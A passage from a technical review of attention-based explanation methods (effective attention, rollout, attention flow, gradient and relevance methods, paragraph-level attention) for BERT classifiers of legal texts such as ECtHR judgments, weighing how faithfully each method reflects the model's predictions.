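Effective attention is the set of numbers with the smallest sum of squares among all those that give the same output. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, it is 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43 for both sets of weights. Multiplying these numbers by the values and adding the results gives 2, but the numbers themselves sum to only 0.86. The third token now has the highest score, although the first set gave it a weight of 0.2. Effective attention can also be negative. If the first value were −1, the first token's effective weight in the first set would be −0.11. Effective attention is useful for removing weight that had no effect, but the results are not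 shares of attention, so a heat-map with a scale from 0 to 1 would misrepresent them.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested whether effective attention leads to different conclusions. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five language tasks with texts of up to 128 tokens. For each head, they used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to find the part of the weights that the value vectors cancelled out, and subtracted it. A small neural network then sorted the resulting pictures by visual pattern. Vertical stripes usually mean attention to separators, while blocks mean attention among the words within a passage. The table gives the percentage of pictures with each pattern for four of the tasks.

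| Task | Vertical stripes: standard | Vertical stripes: effective | Blocks: standard | Blocks: effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| How similar are two sentences? | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |
| Is a film review positive? | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |

On the three tasks with pairs of texts, the stripes became much rarer and the blocks much more common, but little changed for film reviews. Sun and Marasović also looked at the last-layer row that updates [CLS]. On most tasks, the separator and punctuation lost much of their weight in that row, and nouns, verbs and pronouns gained weight. Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention for studying how BERT works.

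The change is surprisingly large for the task of comparing two sentences' meanings. Brunner and colleagues measured an average of 58 tokens per text in this dataset, and they found that standard and effective attention are identical for texts with fewer than 64 tokens. Sun and Marasović's calculation may have included padding, the filler tokens that software adds to bring short texts to a fixed length. If so, the padding would explain part of the difference in the table. Long judgments that fill the input would not have this problem.

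Kobayashi and colleagues found that [CLS] contributed little, while Sun and Marasović found that it kept its weight in effective attention. They used different measures, and only Sun and Marasović fine-tuned their models. Fine-tuning may explain the different results, because it gives [CLS] its role in classification. For a legal classifier, this is a reason to be more cautious about hiding [CLS] than about hiding the separator.

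*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a variant called efficient attention, whose weights always sum to one. In the example, it turns both sets of weights into one third for each token. Efficient attention weights can be negative, although the paper claims to prove otherwise, so readers cannot always interpret them as shares. With the same values of 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15, which sum to one and give the right output of 1.03. The variant is still a valid way to compare two sets of weights, because sets that produce the same output always have the same efficient attention.

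### Which weights a head can actually produce

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues considered only the second half of the computation, in which the head multiplies weights by values. The head must first compute those weights from queries and keys, which, like the values, have only 64 numbers each. For a 512-token text, the table of scores has 512 rows, but at most 64 can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those. The head therefore cannot produce many of the sets of weights that would give the same output.

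To test this, they trained a small classifier on film reviews and selected reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to construct 1,000 alternative tables of weights. Every alternative required a table of scores with more than 64 independent rows, so the head could not have produced any of them.

Counting equations for a single row gives a similar result. Suppose only the query for [CLS] can change, while the keys and values stay fixed. The query has 64 numbers, and keeping the output the same imposes 64 equations, so in general any small change to the query changes the output. There is more freedom if the keys can change too.

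The experiment used random alternatives, so it does not rule out every alternative. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are more closely tied to the output than Brunner and colleagues suggested, but that they are still "prone to be non-unique" and therefore unfit for interpretation. The closer tie to the output is convincing, and it means that the figure of 447 directions overstates how arbitrary a trained model's weights are. However, the size of a weight still does not measure its influence. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, removing the token with a weight of 0.6 has no effect, whether or not the head could have produced other weights.

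Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried a different design, in which each value vector has 512 numbers and the model adds the heads' outputs together. The weights were then uniquely determined for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of the usual 64 numbers, accuracy on film reviews was 0.877, compared with 0.803 for the ordinary design. These were single-layer models trained from scratch. Applying the design to LEGAL-BERT would mean repeating its pre-training, so it is an option for people building a new legal model but not for those who want to explain an existing one.

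## Following attention through the layers back to the words

Suppose an attention display of BERT's twelfth and last layer shows a thick line from [CLS] to "heir". The weight applies to the vector at the position of "heir", and eleven layers have already mixed other words into that vector. In "the heir who renounced the inheritance", it may contain as much information about the renunciation as about the heir. Several methods try to trace attention back through the layers to the original words. Some also use gradients and so can give a different explanation for each label.

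### How much of a word remains in its vector

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in a standard BERT-base on 408 texts averaging 58 tokens. They calculated how much a small change in each input token would change each vector in every layer, then converted each vector's results into shares that sum to 100%.

| After layer | Median share from the token's own input | Positions where another token had the largest share |
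|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

A head in layer 12 uses the vectors that layer 11 produced. About 30% of those vectors (last column) already depended more on some other word than on the word printed at their position, so a last-layer line can lead to a word that was not the main contributor. The other word is often nearby, since immediate neighbours contributed the most in every layer, but distant words gained influence in the upper layers.

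A share of 10.7% is still about six times what a token would have if all 58 contributed equally. The last-layer vector at "heir" is also usually still recognisable as "heir", even though other tokens contributed most to it. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear transformation to convert last-layer vectors back into input vectors, and the closest match among the tokens of the same text was the right one 93% of the time. These figures come from short texts and a model without fine-tuning, so they could differ for a legal classifier reading 512 tokens.

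### Residual connections and feed-forward layers

The model adds the attention heads' output to each token's existing vector through a shortcut called a residual connection. Without this connection, a token with zero attention weight on itself would lose all the information its vector carried from the layer below.

This matters most for [CLS]. If a head in layer 5 brings information about "renounced" into the [CLS] vector, the residual connections can carry it from there to the classifier. "Renounced" may then receive almost no weight in layer 12 and still determine the prediction. A display of the last layer's attention weights shows only what [CLS] collects in that layer.

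The feed-forward network that follows the attention heads can strengthen, suppress or combine their outputs, and it has its own residual connection. The model also rescales the vectors in every layer. None of these operations assigns a weight between two words, so an attention display does not show them.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of combining the layers. The simpler one is attention rollout. It first averages the heads of each layer into one table, A. It then averages that table with the identity matrix, I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

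Ã = 0.5A + 0.5I

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, as if half of each new vector came from the old one. Finally, rollout multiplies the tables of all the layers, with the last layer on the left:

rollout = Ã₁₂ Ã₁₁ … Ã₁

The [CLS] row of the result gives each input token a score, and the scores sum to one. The order of multiplication matters, and some papers number the layers from the output down, so an analyst who copies a formula should check which layer comes first.

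Suppose a two-layer model processes two tokens, "heir" and "renounces". In the last layer, "heir" gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to "renounces".

| Row | Attention weights (heir, renounces) | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, "heir" | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| First layer, "renounces" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Last layer, "heir" | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.60, 0.40 |

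Information from the word "heir" can reach the final vector for "heir" along two paths. It can stay at its own position throughout, which contributes 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, or pass through the position of "renounces", which contributes 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, for a total of 0.67. The same calculation for "renounces" gives 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.33. The last-layer display would show "renounces" as four times as important as "heir", while rollout shows "heir" as twice as important.

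*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains rollout as a sum over paths. In BERT-base, a 512-token text has 512¹¹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) paths between an input word and the final [CLS] vector. Multiplying the attention tables adds up the weights of all these paths without listing them.

The weight of one half for the residual connection is assumed, not measured in the model. If the residual connection carried four fifths of each vector instead, "heir" would score 0.84 in the example. With no residual connection, it would score 0.58. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the rescaling, and it averages over heads, so an idle head counts as much as an active one. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's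 vectors change.

These omissions can produce a clearly wrong result. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) applies rollout to DINOv2-L, an image model with 24 layers. According to rollout, every position ends up with nearly the same mixture of the input. If so, the model could hardly tell one part of an image from another, yet it performs well on tasks that require this. BERT-base has half as many layers, so the effect may be weaker. An analyst can check by comparing the rollout scores for [CLS] with those for an arbitrary comma. If they are almost the same, the picture contains little information specific to classification.

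### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. It calculates the most that could flow between a final vector and an input token without exceeding any pipe's capacity, so each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe.

In the example, the path that stays at "heir" can carry 0.60 and the path through "renounces" can carry 0.25, so "heir" scores 0.85. "Renounces" scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The method calculates each maximum separately, so the two scores add up to 1.30 and are not shares. Flow also tends to give similar scores to a group of important words, while rollout singles out a few.

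Attention flow is slow to compute. In the worst case, the time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length can multiply the time by 16. This makes it a poor choice for long texts such as court judgments, and later comparisons often leave it out.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key". They compared the scores with the effect of replacing each word with a placeholder, and with gradients. They repeated the gradient comparison on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify film-review sentences. The table gives rank correlations for the last layer.

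| Method | Verb task: replacing words | Verb task: gradients | Film reviews: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The improvement on the verb task is large, but it almost disappears on DistilBERT, which is much closer to a legal classifier. The film-review figures come from only 100 sentences. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because both methods greatly simplify the model.

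### Gradient-weighted attention

Like raw attention, rollout gives the same picture for every label, even when a classifier has 345 articles to choose from.

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of a chosen label's score with respect to that weight. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, apply this to the last-layer row that updates [CLS]. The numbers below are invented for a text that might fall under Article 456 (when and where a succession opens) or Article 457 (inheritance by law or by will).

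| Word | Attention weight | Gradient, Art. 456 | Product, Art. 456 | Gradient, Art. 457 | Product, Art. 457 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| death | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.4 | −0.12 |
| will | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

"Will" has the larger weight, but it counts against Article 456. A lawyer who asks why the model preferred Article 456 to Article 457 can get a usable answer from the products but not from the weights.

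The gradient also depends on the length and direction of the value vectors and on every later step up to the label's score, but it still describes only a tiny change. In the earlier example with values of 1, 2 and 3 and weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the products would be 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6 if the head's output were itself the label's score. The middle token would rank first, although removing it has no effect. If the calculation covers only the last layer, it still scores mixed vectors rather than words.

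Chen and colleagues tested plausibility, not faithfulness, by comparing the method with last-layer attention and rollout on news sentences in which experts had highlighted the biased words. Gradient-weighted attention generally did well in BERT, but no method was best across both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa.

### Relevance through all the layers

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combines gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backwards through the network. The propagation starts by giving the chosen label a relevance of 1 and all other labels 0. Each unit then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and a value of 3, to which its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes back 0.4 and 0.2. Total relevance stays the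 same from layer to layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that attention weights lack this property.

When the calculation reaches an attention table, every weight in it has both a relevance and a gradient for the chosen label. Chefer and colleagues multiply the two, keep only the positive products and average over the heads:

Ā = I + average over heads of (gradient × relevance)⁺

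The method multiplies the tables from each layer together, as in rollout, then takes the [CLS] row. Relevance passes back through the feed-forward networks and residual connections, so the scores reflect parts of the model that rollout ignores.

An analyst can run the calculation separately for Articles 456 and 457 and compare the results. This is advisable because the formula discards negative products, so the map for Article 456 shows words that favoured it but not words that counted against it.

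Chefer and colleagues tested the method on a BERT classifier of film reviews, where people had marked the passages that justified each label. It matched those passages better than rollout, last-layer attention and the other methods they tried, whether they highlighted 10 tokens or 80, which is again evidence of plausibility. Their faithfulness tests used an image model. They hid the highest-scoring pixels first and measured the model's accuracy, so a lower figure means a better ranking. The result was 17.0% for their method, 20.1% for rollout and 24.0% for raw attention. Applying their method to the last layer alone gave 18.0%, so most of the gain came from relevance and gradients rather than from following attention through the layers.

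### Choosing heads and layers for each text

In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) keep the raw weights but search for the best way to combine them. They average the heads' tables, multiply them or select a single head, and do the same for the layers. They then reduce the final table to one score per token in one of four ways, such as taking the [CLS] row or averaging the columns. For BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, this gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 possible explanations of each prediction.

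To choose among the combinations, the method replaces each token in turn with a placeholder and records how much the label's probability falls. If a token has a positive score, the explanation gains points when the probability falls and loses points when it rises. The points count fully for the top-ranked token, half for the second, a third for the third and so on. One version of the method chooses the best combination for each text, and another does so for each text and label. A third version needs less computation because it chooses one combination for a batch of texts and reuses it for later texts.

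The table gives BERT's results on this test. "Standard attention" is the [CLS] row of the attention weights, averaged over heads and layers. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Biomedical abstracts, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.011 | 0.180 | 0.114 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.062 | 0.487 | 0.307 |
| Standard attention | 0.132 | 0.455 | 0.239 |
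| One combination for the batch | 0.137 | 0.465 | 0.240 |
| Best combination for each text | 0.242 | 0.528 | 0.349 |
| Best combination for each text and label | 0.242 | 0.528 | 0.417 |

Choosing a combination separately for each text produces high scores, but the method selects each combination using the same test that produces the scores in the table. With 784 candidates, some would fit well by chance. The batch version better shows what a good fixed combination can achieve. It hardly improved on standard attention on these three datasets, but on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 0.453, against 0.246 for standard attention.

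The selection did not use human highlights, so agreement with them offers a separate check. On this measure, the batch version had a better average rank than either version that chose for each text. Integrated gradients beat all three on hate speech and biomedical abstracts. Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, so these results do not prove that the individually chosen explanations are less faithful, but they do not support the large gains in the table.

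It is also doubtful whether the chosen visualisation still shows how the model made its decision. The weights come from the model, but an external test determines which of them the reader sees. The explanation for one case might use head 3 of layer 2, and the next might use an average over all layers. A lawyer could not compare the two highlights because they would show different quantities.

A simpler objection is that, to choose a picture, the method must first measure how the prediction changes when each token is replaced. Those measurements would get the highest possible score on the test. An analyst could show them directly, with their signs, instead of looking for an attention picture that resembles them. Using attention doesn't save time either, since choosing a combination for one film review took 132 seconds on average, compared with 3 seconds for integrated gradients and 27 for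 LIME.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network to turn attention weights into human-like highlights. For each token, the network receives 24 weights from BERT's last layer. Twelve measure how much [CLS] draws on the token, and the other twelve measure how much the token draws on [CLS]. The resulting highlights matched human ones better than those from 13 existing methods. But the second twelve weights update vectors that the classifier never uses, so they cannot have affected the prediction. The network can learn from them which tokens people would expect to see highlighted, but those may not be the tokens the classifier relied on.

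### How the methods compare on BERT

In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) ran one of the broadest recent comparisons, testing 12 methods on BERT-base classifiers for product, business and film reviews. They removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. If a ranking is good, the probability should fall a lot when the top-ranked tokens are removed first, and only a little when the bottom-ranked tokens are removed first. They also checked whether a method ranked the tokens differently for a different label. The first two columns of figures are averages over four datasets.

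| Method | Fall, top tokens first | Fall, bottom tokens first | Rank correlation between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.389 | 0.158 | 1.00 |
| Rollout | 0.319 | 0.199 | 1.00 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.071 | 0.689 | below 0.05 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.456 | 0.107 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| TIS, which masks groups of tokens | 0.534 | 0.143 | below 0.05 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.696 | 0.075 | below 0.05 |

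Rollout did worse than the last layer alone, so following attention through the layers does not reliably improve on raw attention. Chefer and colleagues' method did better than both. The last column shows that raw attention and rollout each give the same ranking whichever label is being explained. A low correlation between the rankings for different labels is only a minimum requirement, though, because random scores would achieve it too.

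Attention multiplied by its gradient performed very badly. However, removing the tokens it ranked lowest caused almost as large a fall as removing those the winning method ranked highest, so its ranking would have been one of the best in the table if reversed. The most likely explanation is a sign error, for instance from using the gradient of the model's error instead of the gradient of the label's score. The result is therefore weak evidence against the method, and a good reason for analysts to test their own software on a few obvious examples.

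Contrast-CAT, Han and colleagues' own method, compares each token's vectors with those from training texts for which the model gives the label a probability near zero. It multiplies the differences by gradients and attention weights and sums the results over all layers. It repeats this with 30 reference texts and keeps only the maps that do best when it deletes their top tokens. This last step resembles the test in the table and accounts for most of the method's lead. Without it, the average in the first column was 0.556, only slightly above the 0.534 for TIS. Contrast-CAT also needs suitable reference texts for every label, which could be hard to find for rarely applied articles.

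Relevance propagation has weaknesses that a removal test may not expose. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4. AttnLRP, a recent version of the method, splits relevance equally at each multiplication. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The result is 24 both times, and setting any of the numbers to zero would reduce it to zero. The explanation can therefore depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation.

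You et al. also compared several methods with leave-one-out scores on BERT-base. On film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.08 for rollout, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, a version that treats the attention weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the value vectors. CP-LRP gave the closest match, but it ignores how the head computed those weights. It therefore assigns no relevance to a word for directing attention to another word, as "not" or "unless" might do in a statute.

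On full film reviews, CP-LRP's correlation dropped to 0.26 and rollout's to 0.04. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts convey more overlapping information, which is probably true of judgments too. Legal classifiers also have many more labels than these review tasks, most of which have only two, positive and negative. With two labels, evidence against one is evidence for the other, but with 345 articles, a word like "inheritance" can favour dozens at once. A map for the predicted article may therefore highlight that word even though it did not help the classifier choose that article over the next most likely one.

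## Attention over sentences and paragraphs in long legal documents

Most judgments are several times longer than BERT's limit of 512 tokens. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) introduced a dataset of about 11,500 ECtHR cases. In the training cases, the facts alone average 2,421 words, divided into 43 paragraphs. Namazov and colleagues' newer collection averages 2,800 tokens per case. Raising BERT's limit would take much more computation, since each head would need about 7.8 million attention weights for 2,800 tokens. Splitting the text into six chunks reduces this to at most 1.6 million.

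A hierarchical model first uses BERT to produce a [CLS] vector for each paragraph separately. A smaller component then combines these vectors into one document vector, often with pooling attention, and passes it to the classifier. Chalkidis and colleagues called their model of this kind HIER-BERT, and Namazov and colleagues still used a version of it in 2026.

HIER-BERT scored an F1 of 82.0 at predicting whether the Court had found any violation, while ordinary BERT, which received only part of each case, scored 17.0. Chalkidis and colleagues attributed the gap to the missing text, but this is probably wrong. BERT's recall, averaged over the two outcomes, was exactly 50%, the score a model gets by giving the same answer for every case. In a 2022 Stanford course project, *From RoBERTa to aLEXa*, Haas and Skreta repeated the comparison with a much lower learning rate. BERT then scored 82.6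 from the first 512 tokens alone and a hierarchical version scored 83.3, so the rest of the case added very little on this task.

### The pooled document vector

With pooling attention, the document vector d is a weighted average of the paragraph vectors c:

d = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃c₃ + …

To find the weights a, the model transforms each paragraph vector, takes its dot product with a learned vector u, and applies softmax to the resulting scores. The vector u works like a query, except that it is the same for every document.

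These weights affect the prediction more directly than the ones inside BERT, because the document vector d goes straight to the classifier, with no later attention layer or residual connection to carry a paragraph's information around them. They still don't show whether a paragraph counts for or against a label, which Lopardo and colleagues also found for words. If the classifier is a single linear layer that multiplies d by a row of numbers w for each label, each paragraph adds its weight times w·c to the label's score, where c is the paragraph's vector. These contributions are almost as easy to calculate as the weights and would be better to show.

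The contribution shown for a paragraph may come partly from other paragraphs. Many hierarchical models mix information between paragraph vectors before pooling them, so the vector for paragraph 12 may partly describe paragraph 3. In the 2019 experiments on single-layer attention, weights were more informative without this mixing. An analyst should therefore check whether the model encodes each paragraph separately until it applies the attention weights.

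### One colour per label on EU legislation

Label-wise attention gives each label its own attention weights, and so its own document vector, whereas ordinary pooling attention uses the same weights for every label. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues applied it to 57,000 EU legislative documents in *Extreme Multi-Label Legal Text Classification* (2019). The Publications Office of the EU had tagged each document with about five subject labels, such as "citrus fruit" or "health control", and 4,271 different labels occur in the collection.

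Chalkidis and colleagues used a recurrent network rather than BERT, and it weighted words rather than paragraphs. They displayed the weights as a heat-map with a different colour for each label, showing which words received the most weight for "import" and which for "Spain". This is more informative than a single-colour map when a document has several labels. Using separate weights for each label hardly affected accuracy, with a score of 0.766 for the top five labels, compared with 0.758 for a similar network with one set of weights. They left open how far such maps explain predictions.

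Softmax makes the weights for each label sum to one, even for the thousands of labels the model rejects. A map for "citrus fruit" on a regulation about fishing would therefore still have a darkest word. Only the predicted probability shows whether the model accepted the label.

In newer models, "label-wise attention" may refer to weights on possible outcomes rather than on text. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (2026) uses ModernBERT to compress a case into one vector, then compares that vector with a learned vector for each possible outcome. The weights sum to one across the outcomes, so they cannot highlight a passage. The paper reports that this worked better than weighting tokens, whose information ModernBERT's own attention had already mixed.

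### Paragraph displays for ECtHR cases

A figure in Chalkidis and colleagues' 2019 study of ECtHR cases shows two levels of attention, again from a recurrent network. Coloured words show the weights within each paragraph, and bars in the margin show the weights of the paragraphs. In this case, the Court had found a violation of Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The weights are high for paragraphs 2 to 4, which describe how police officers beat the applicant for several hours and how he was diagnosed with concussion. The first paragraph also has a high weight, and Chalkidis and colleagues consider this a mistake because the paragraph seems irrelevant.

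The first paragraph may well have mattered to the model, though. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that about 2,600 of the dataset's 7,100 training cases were inadmissible, meaning that the Court had rejected them on formal or procedural grounds. The dataset labels these cases as non-violations. Almost all of them open with a formulaic sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation, which is missing from the facts of admissible cases. Half of all training cases are labelled as violations, but the share rises to about 79% when the inadmissible ones are excluded. A model can therefore learn that a violation is more likely when the opening paragraph lacks this sentence. This would also help explain why BERT did so well with only the first 512 tokens.

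If so, the high weight on the first paragraph reflected what the prediction depended on, even though the paragraph had no legal relevance. Deleting the paragraph and rerunning the model would have tested this. Chalkidis and colleagues wrote that attention scores are "far from being justifications that legal practitioners could trust".

The two levels are also easy to misread. A word with a weight of 0.5 in a paragraph with a weight of 0.02 has a combined weight of 0.01. A word with a weight of 0.1 in a paragraph with a weight of 0.4 has a combined weight of 0.04, but looks much paler than the first word.

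Haas and Skreta tried to make paragraph weights more useful by training them directly. Their model, aLEXa, encodes each paragraph with BERT and passes the paragraph vectors through a single Transformer layer. They chose one layer because weights from several stacked layers are harder to attribute to particular paragraphs. They trained aLEXa to predict the outcome and also to predict, from the attention weights, which paragraphs the Court would cite in its reasoning, a method they call attention forcing. The citations were available for about half of the training cases.

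Attention forcing made little difference to predicting violations, with an F1 of 83.4 against 83.2 for a similar model without it. On the harder task of predicting which articles were violated, aLEXa scored only 46.5, while LEGAL-BERT scored 62.1 from the first 512 tokens. Haas and Skreta nevertheless write that aLEXa solves the problem of justifying predictions. Their evidence is selected examples that they checked by hand, such as a Slovak case about the length of civil proceedings. The highlighted paragraphs look relevant, as expected of a model trained to highlight what the Court cites. But aLEXa could learn to highlight those paragraphs and still base its prediction on others, and Haas and Skreta did not test this by removing the highlighted paragraphs.

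Wang (2026), in *LegalHANOpt*, still treats the word and sentence weights of a hierarchical recurrent network as showing how the network reaches its conclusions. Wang's interpretability score tests plausibility, since it measures how much of the weight falls on text that experts marked as important.

Attention can also select passages without a hierarchical model. Rusnachenko, Markchom and Liang (2023), in *nclu_team at SemEval-2023 Task 6*, kept only the last 510 tokens of Indian judgments. They found the three tokens with the largest attention weights from [CLS] in one head of the last layer, and presented about 128 tokens around each as the explanation. These passages scored only about 4% to 5% on a standard measure of two-word sequences shared with experts' explanations. All the teams in the competition scored between 4.06% and 4.73%, so the measure hardly distinguished between methods.

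### A statute-prediction model that weights sentences

Sachin Pawar and colleagues at TCS Research, an Indian industrial laboratory, present a model called Attention-over-Sentences (AoS) in their December 2025 study, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*. AoS predicts which statutes are relevant to a case, and the researchers tested its attention weights by removing text.

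AoS uses Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to represent whole sentences, to turn each sentence of the case and the text of each statute into a vector of 768 numbers. For each statute, the model converts the statute's vector into a query and the sentence vectors into keys, each with 100 numbers. It compares them as a BERT head does, which gives one weight per sentence. Each statute has three attention heads, and each head produces a weighted average of the sentence vectors. The model joins the three averages and passes them through a small network that predicts whether the statute applies.

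The sentences do not exchange information before the weights apply, so each weight applies to information from one sentence only. A sentence with a weight near zero in all three heads can barely affect the prediction for that statute. However, the small network at the end has a hidden layer, so its output cannot be divided exactly among the sentences the way a linear classifier's output can.

AoS's explanation consists of the sentence with the largest weight in each head. Heads often give the largest weight to the same sentence, so an explanation contains one to three sentences. For Article 14, which prohibits discrimination, one explanation was a sentence alleging that officers had repeatedly referred to the applicant's Roma origin.

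Pawar and colleagues used cases from India's Supreme Court and High Courts, with 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code as labels, and ECtHR cases, with ten Convention articles as labels. For the ECtHR cases, the task was to predict which articles the applicant claimed had been violated. Pawar and colleagues masked every number because some case texts named the correct section or article. AoS ignores the order of sentences and uses at most 150 of them, but its F1 over all predictions on the ECtHR cases was 0.774, close to the 0.804 of a hierarchical LEGAL-BERT. Replacing the statutes' text with random vectors reduced AoS's score to 0.741, so comparing sentences with the wording of the article helped, but the model could learn most of the task without that wording.

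Pawar and colleagues side with Wiegreffe and Pinter in the dispute over attention, and argue that it provides at least partial transparency because it shows some of the model's inner workings. To support this, they checked whether the model still predicted the statute without the explanation sentences, and then with only those sentences.

| | Indian cases | ECtHR cases |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 13,039 | 1,000 |
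| Average sentences per case | 57.1 | 71.7 |
| F1 over all predictions | 0.486 | 0.774 |
| Predictions tested | 59,087 | 1,657 |
| Prediction disappeared without the explanation sentences | 43.0% | 12.2% |
| Prediction remained with only those sentences | 70.9% | 90.2% |

Removing at most three sentences changed 43% of the predictions for the Indian cases, which is a fairly good result. For the ECtHR cases, the model still predicted the same article 88% of the time without the sentences offered as the reason. Pawar and colleagues suggest this is because these cases are longer and more repetitive. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the sentences shown to a lawyer are often only some of the evidence the model could have used.

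### What a random control would add

Pawar and colleagues report no results for randomly chosen sentences, so their percentages are hard to interpret. A control would repeat both tests several times with the same number of random sentences from the same case, preferably of similar length.

The control matters most for the 90.2% result. Long legal documents repeat so much information that a random sample can be enough to classify them. In *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks*, Cabrera-Diego (2025) trained a classifier to sort arbitration documents into 18 types from 20 random chunks of up to 128 tokens each. Its median F-score was 0.871, compared with 0.898 for 62 chunks. Recognising a treaty or a witness statement is easier than predicting an article, but random sentences from an ECtHR case could also preserve many predictions. AoS may be especially likely to keep a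 prediction because its training weighted applicable statutes three times as heavily as inapplicable ones. The 90.2% would be strong evidence for the weights if random sentences preserved 20% of the predictions, but unimpressive if they preserved 80%.

Attention would probably do better than chance on the removal test. Deleting three random sentences out of 72 should rarely change a prediction, so even 12.2% may be well above the random rate. The Indian cases are harder to judge because their lengths vary so much, with a standard deviation of 140 sentences. In a short case, three sentences may be most of the text, and removing any three could change the prediction.

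Another useful control would test whether an explanation is specific to its label. An analyst could give the model only the sentences selected for Article 3 and check whether it also predicts Article 6. If it often did, the sentences would not give a lawyer a good explanation of why the model chose Article 3 in particular.

### Training a model to select paragraphs

Researchers can build a model that must select the text it uses as evidence, instead of interpreting its weights after training. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) did this for ECtHR cases in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, where the model also predicts which articles the applicants claimed had been violated.

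A small version of LEGAL-BERT encodes each paragraph, and two Transformer layers let the paragraphs exchange information. The model then gives each paragraph a score between 0 and 1, keeps those above 0.5 and replaces the vectors of the others with zeros. It takes the largest value in each position across the paragraph vectors to form a document vector, which it passes to the classifier. In ordinary pooling attention, a paragraph with a weight of 0.05 still contributes some information, but this model discards the vector of any paragraph it doesn't keep.

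Without further constraints, the model could keep every paragraph. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore added a penalty whenever the share of selected paragraphs differed from 30%, roughly the share that the Court cites. They also tried a penalty for selections that predicted no better than the paragraphs left out. Another, which they call singularity, penalised selections that predicted no better than a random set, which served as a control during training.

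The best version used the 30% target and the singularity penalty. Its F1 was 70.5 with only the selected paragraphs and 55.9 with only the rejected ones, compared with 73.7 for a model that used the full text with no selection. On average, the probabilities of the correct articles fell by 0.040 with only the selected paragraphs and by 0.204 with only the rejected ones. The difference in F1 is persuasive even without a random control, because the rejected paragraphs led to worse predictions despite being more than twice as numerous. But they still contained a lot of usable evidence, since 55.9 is far above the 30.8 of a random classifier.

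A legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases. For each case, Chalkidis and colleagues took the same number of the model's highest-ranked paragraphs and checked how many the expert had also marked. On average, 53.6% matched, compared with 35.1% for a random selection. Training the model on the paragraphs the Court had cited gave a slightly lower match of 51.4%.

The design ensures that the classifier receives no vector from a rejected paragraph, but the prediction can still depend on that paragraph's text because the Transformer layers have already mixed information across paragraphs. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that some information probably leaks in this way, which may also make the test results look better than they should. A stricter design would select the paragraphs first and give only their text to a separate classifier. Even then, the selection would depend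 on the whole case, and the lawyer would not know why the model chose those paragraphs.

### The words inside a paragraph

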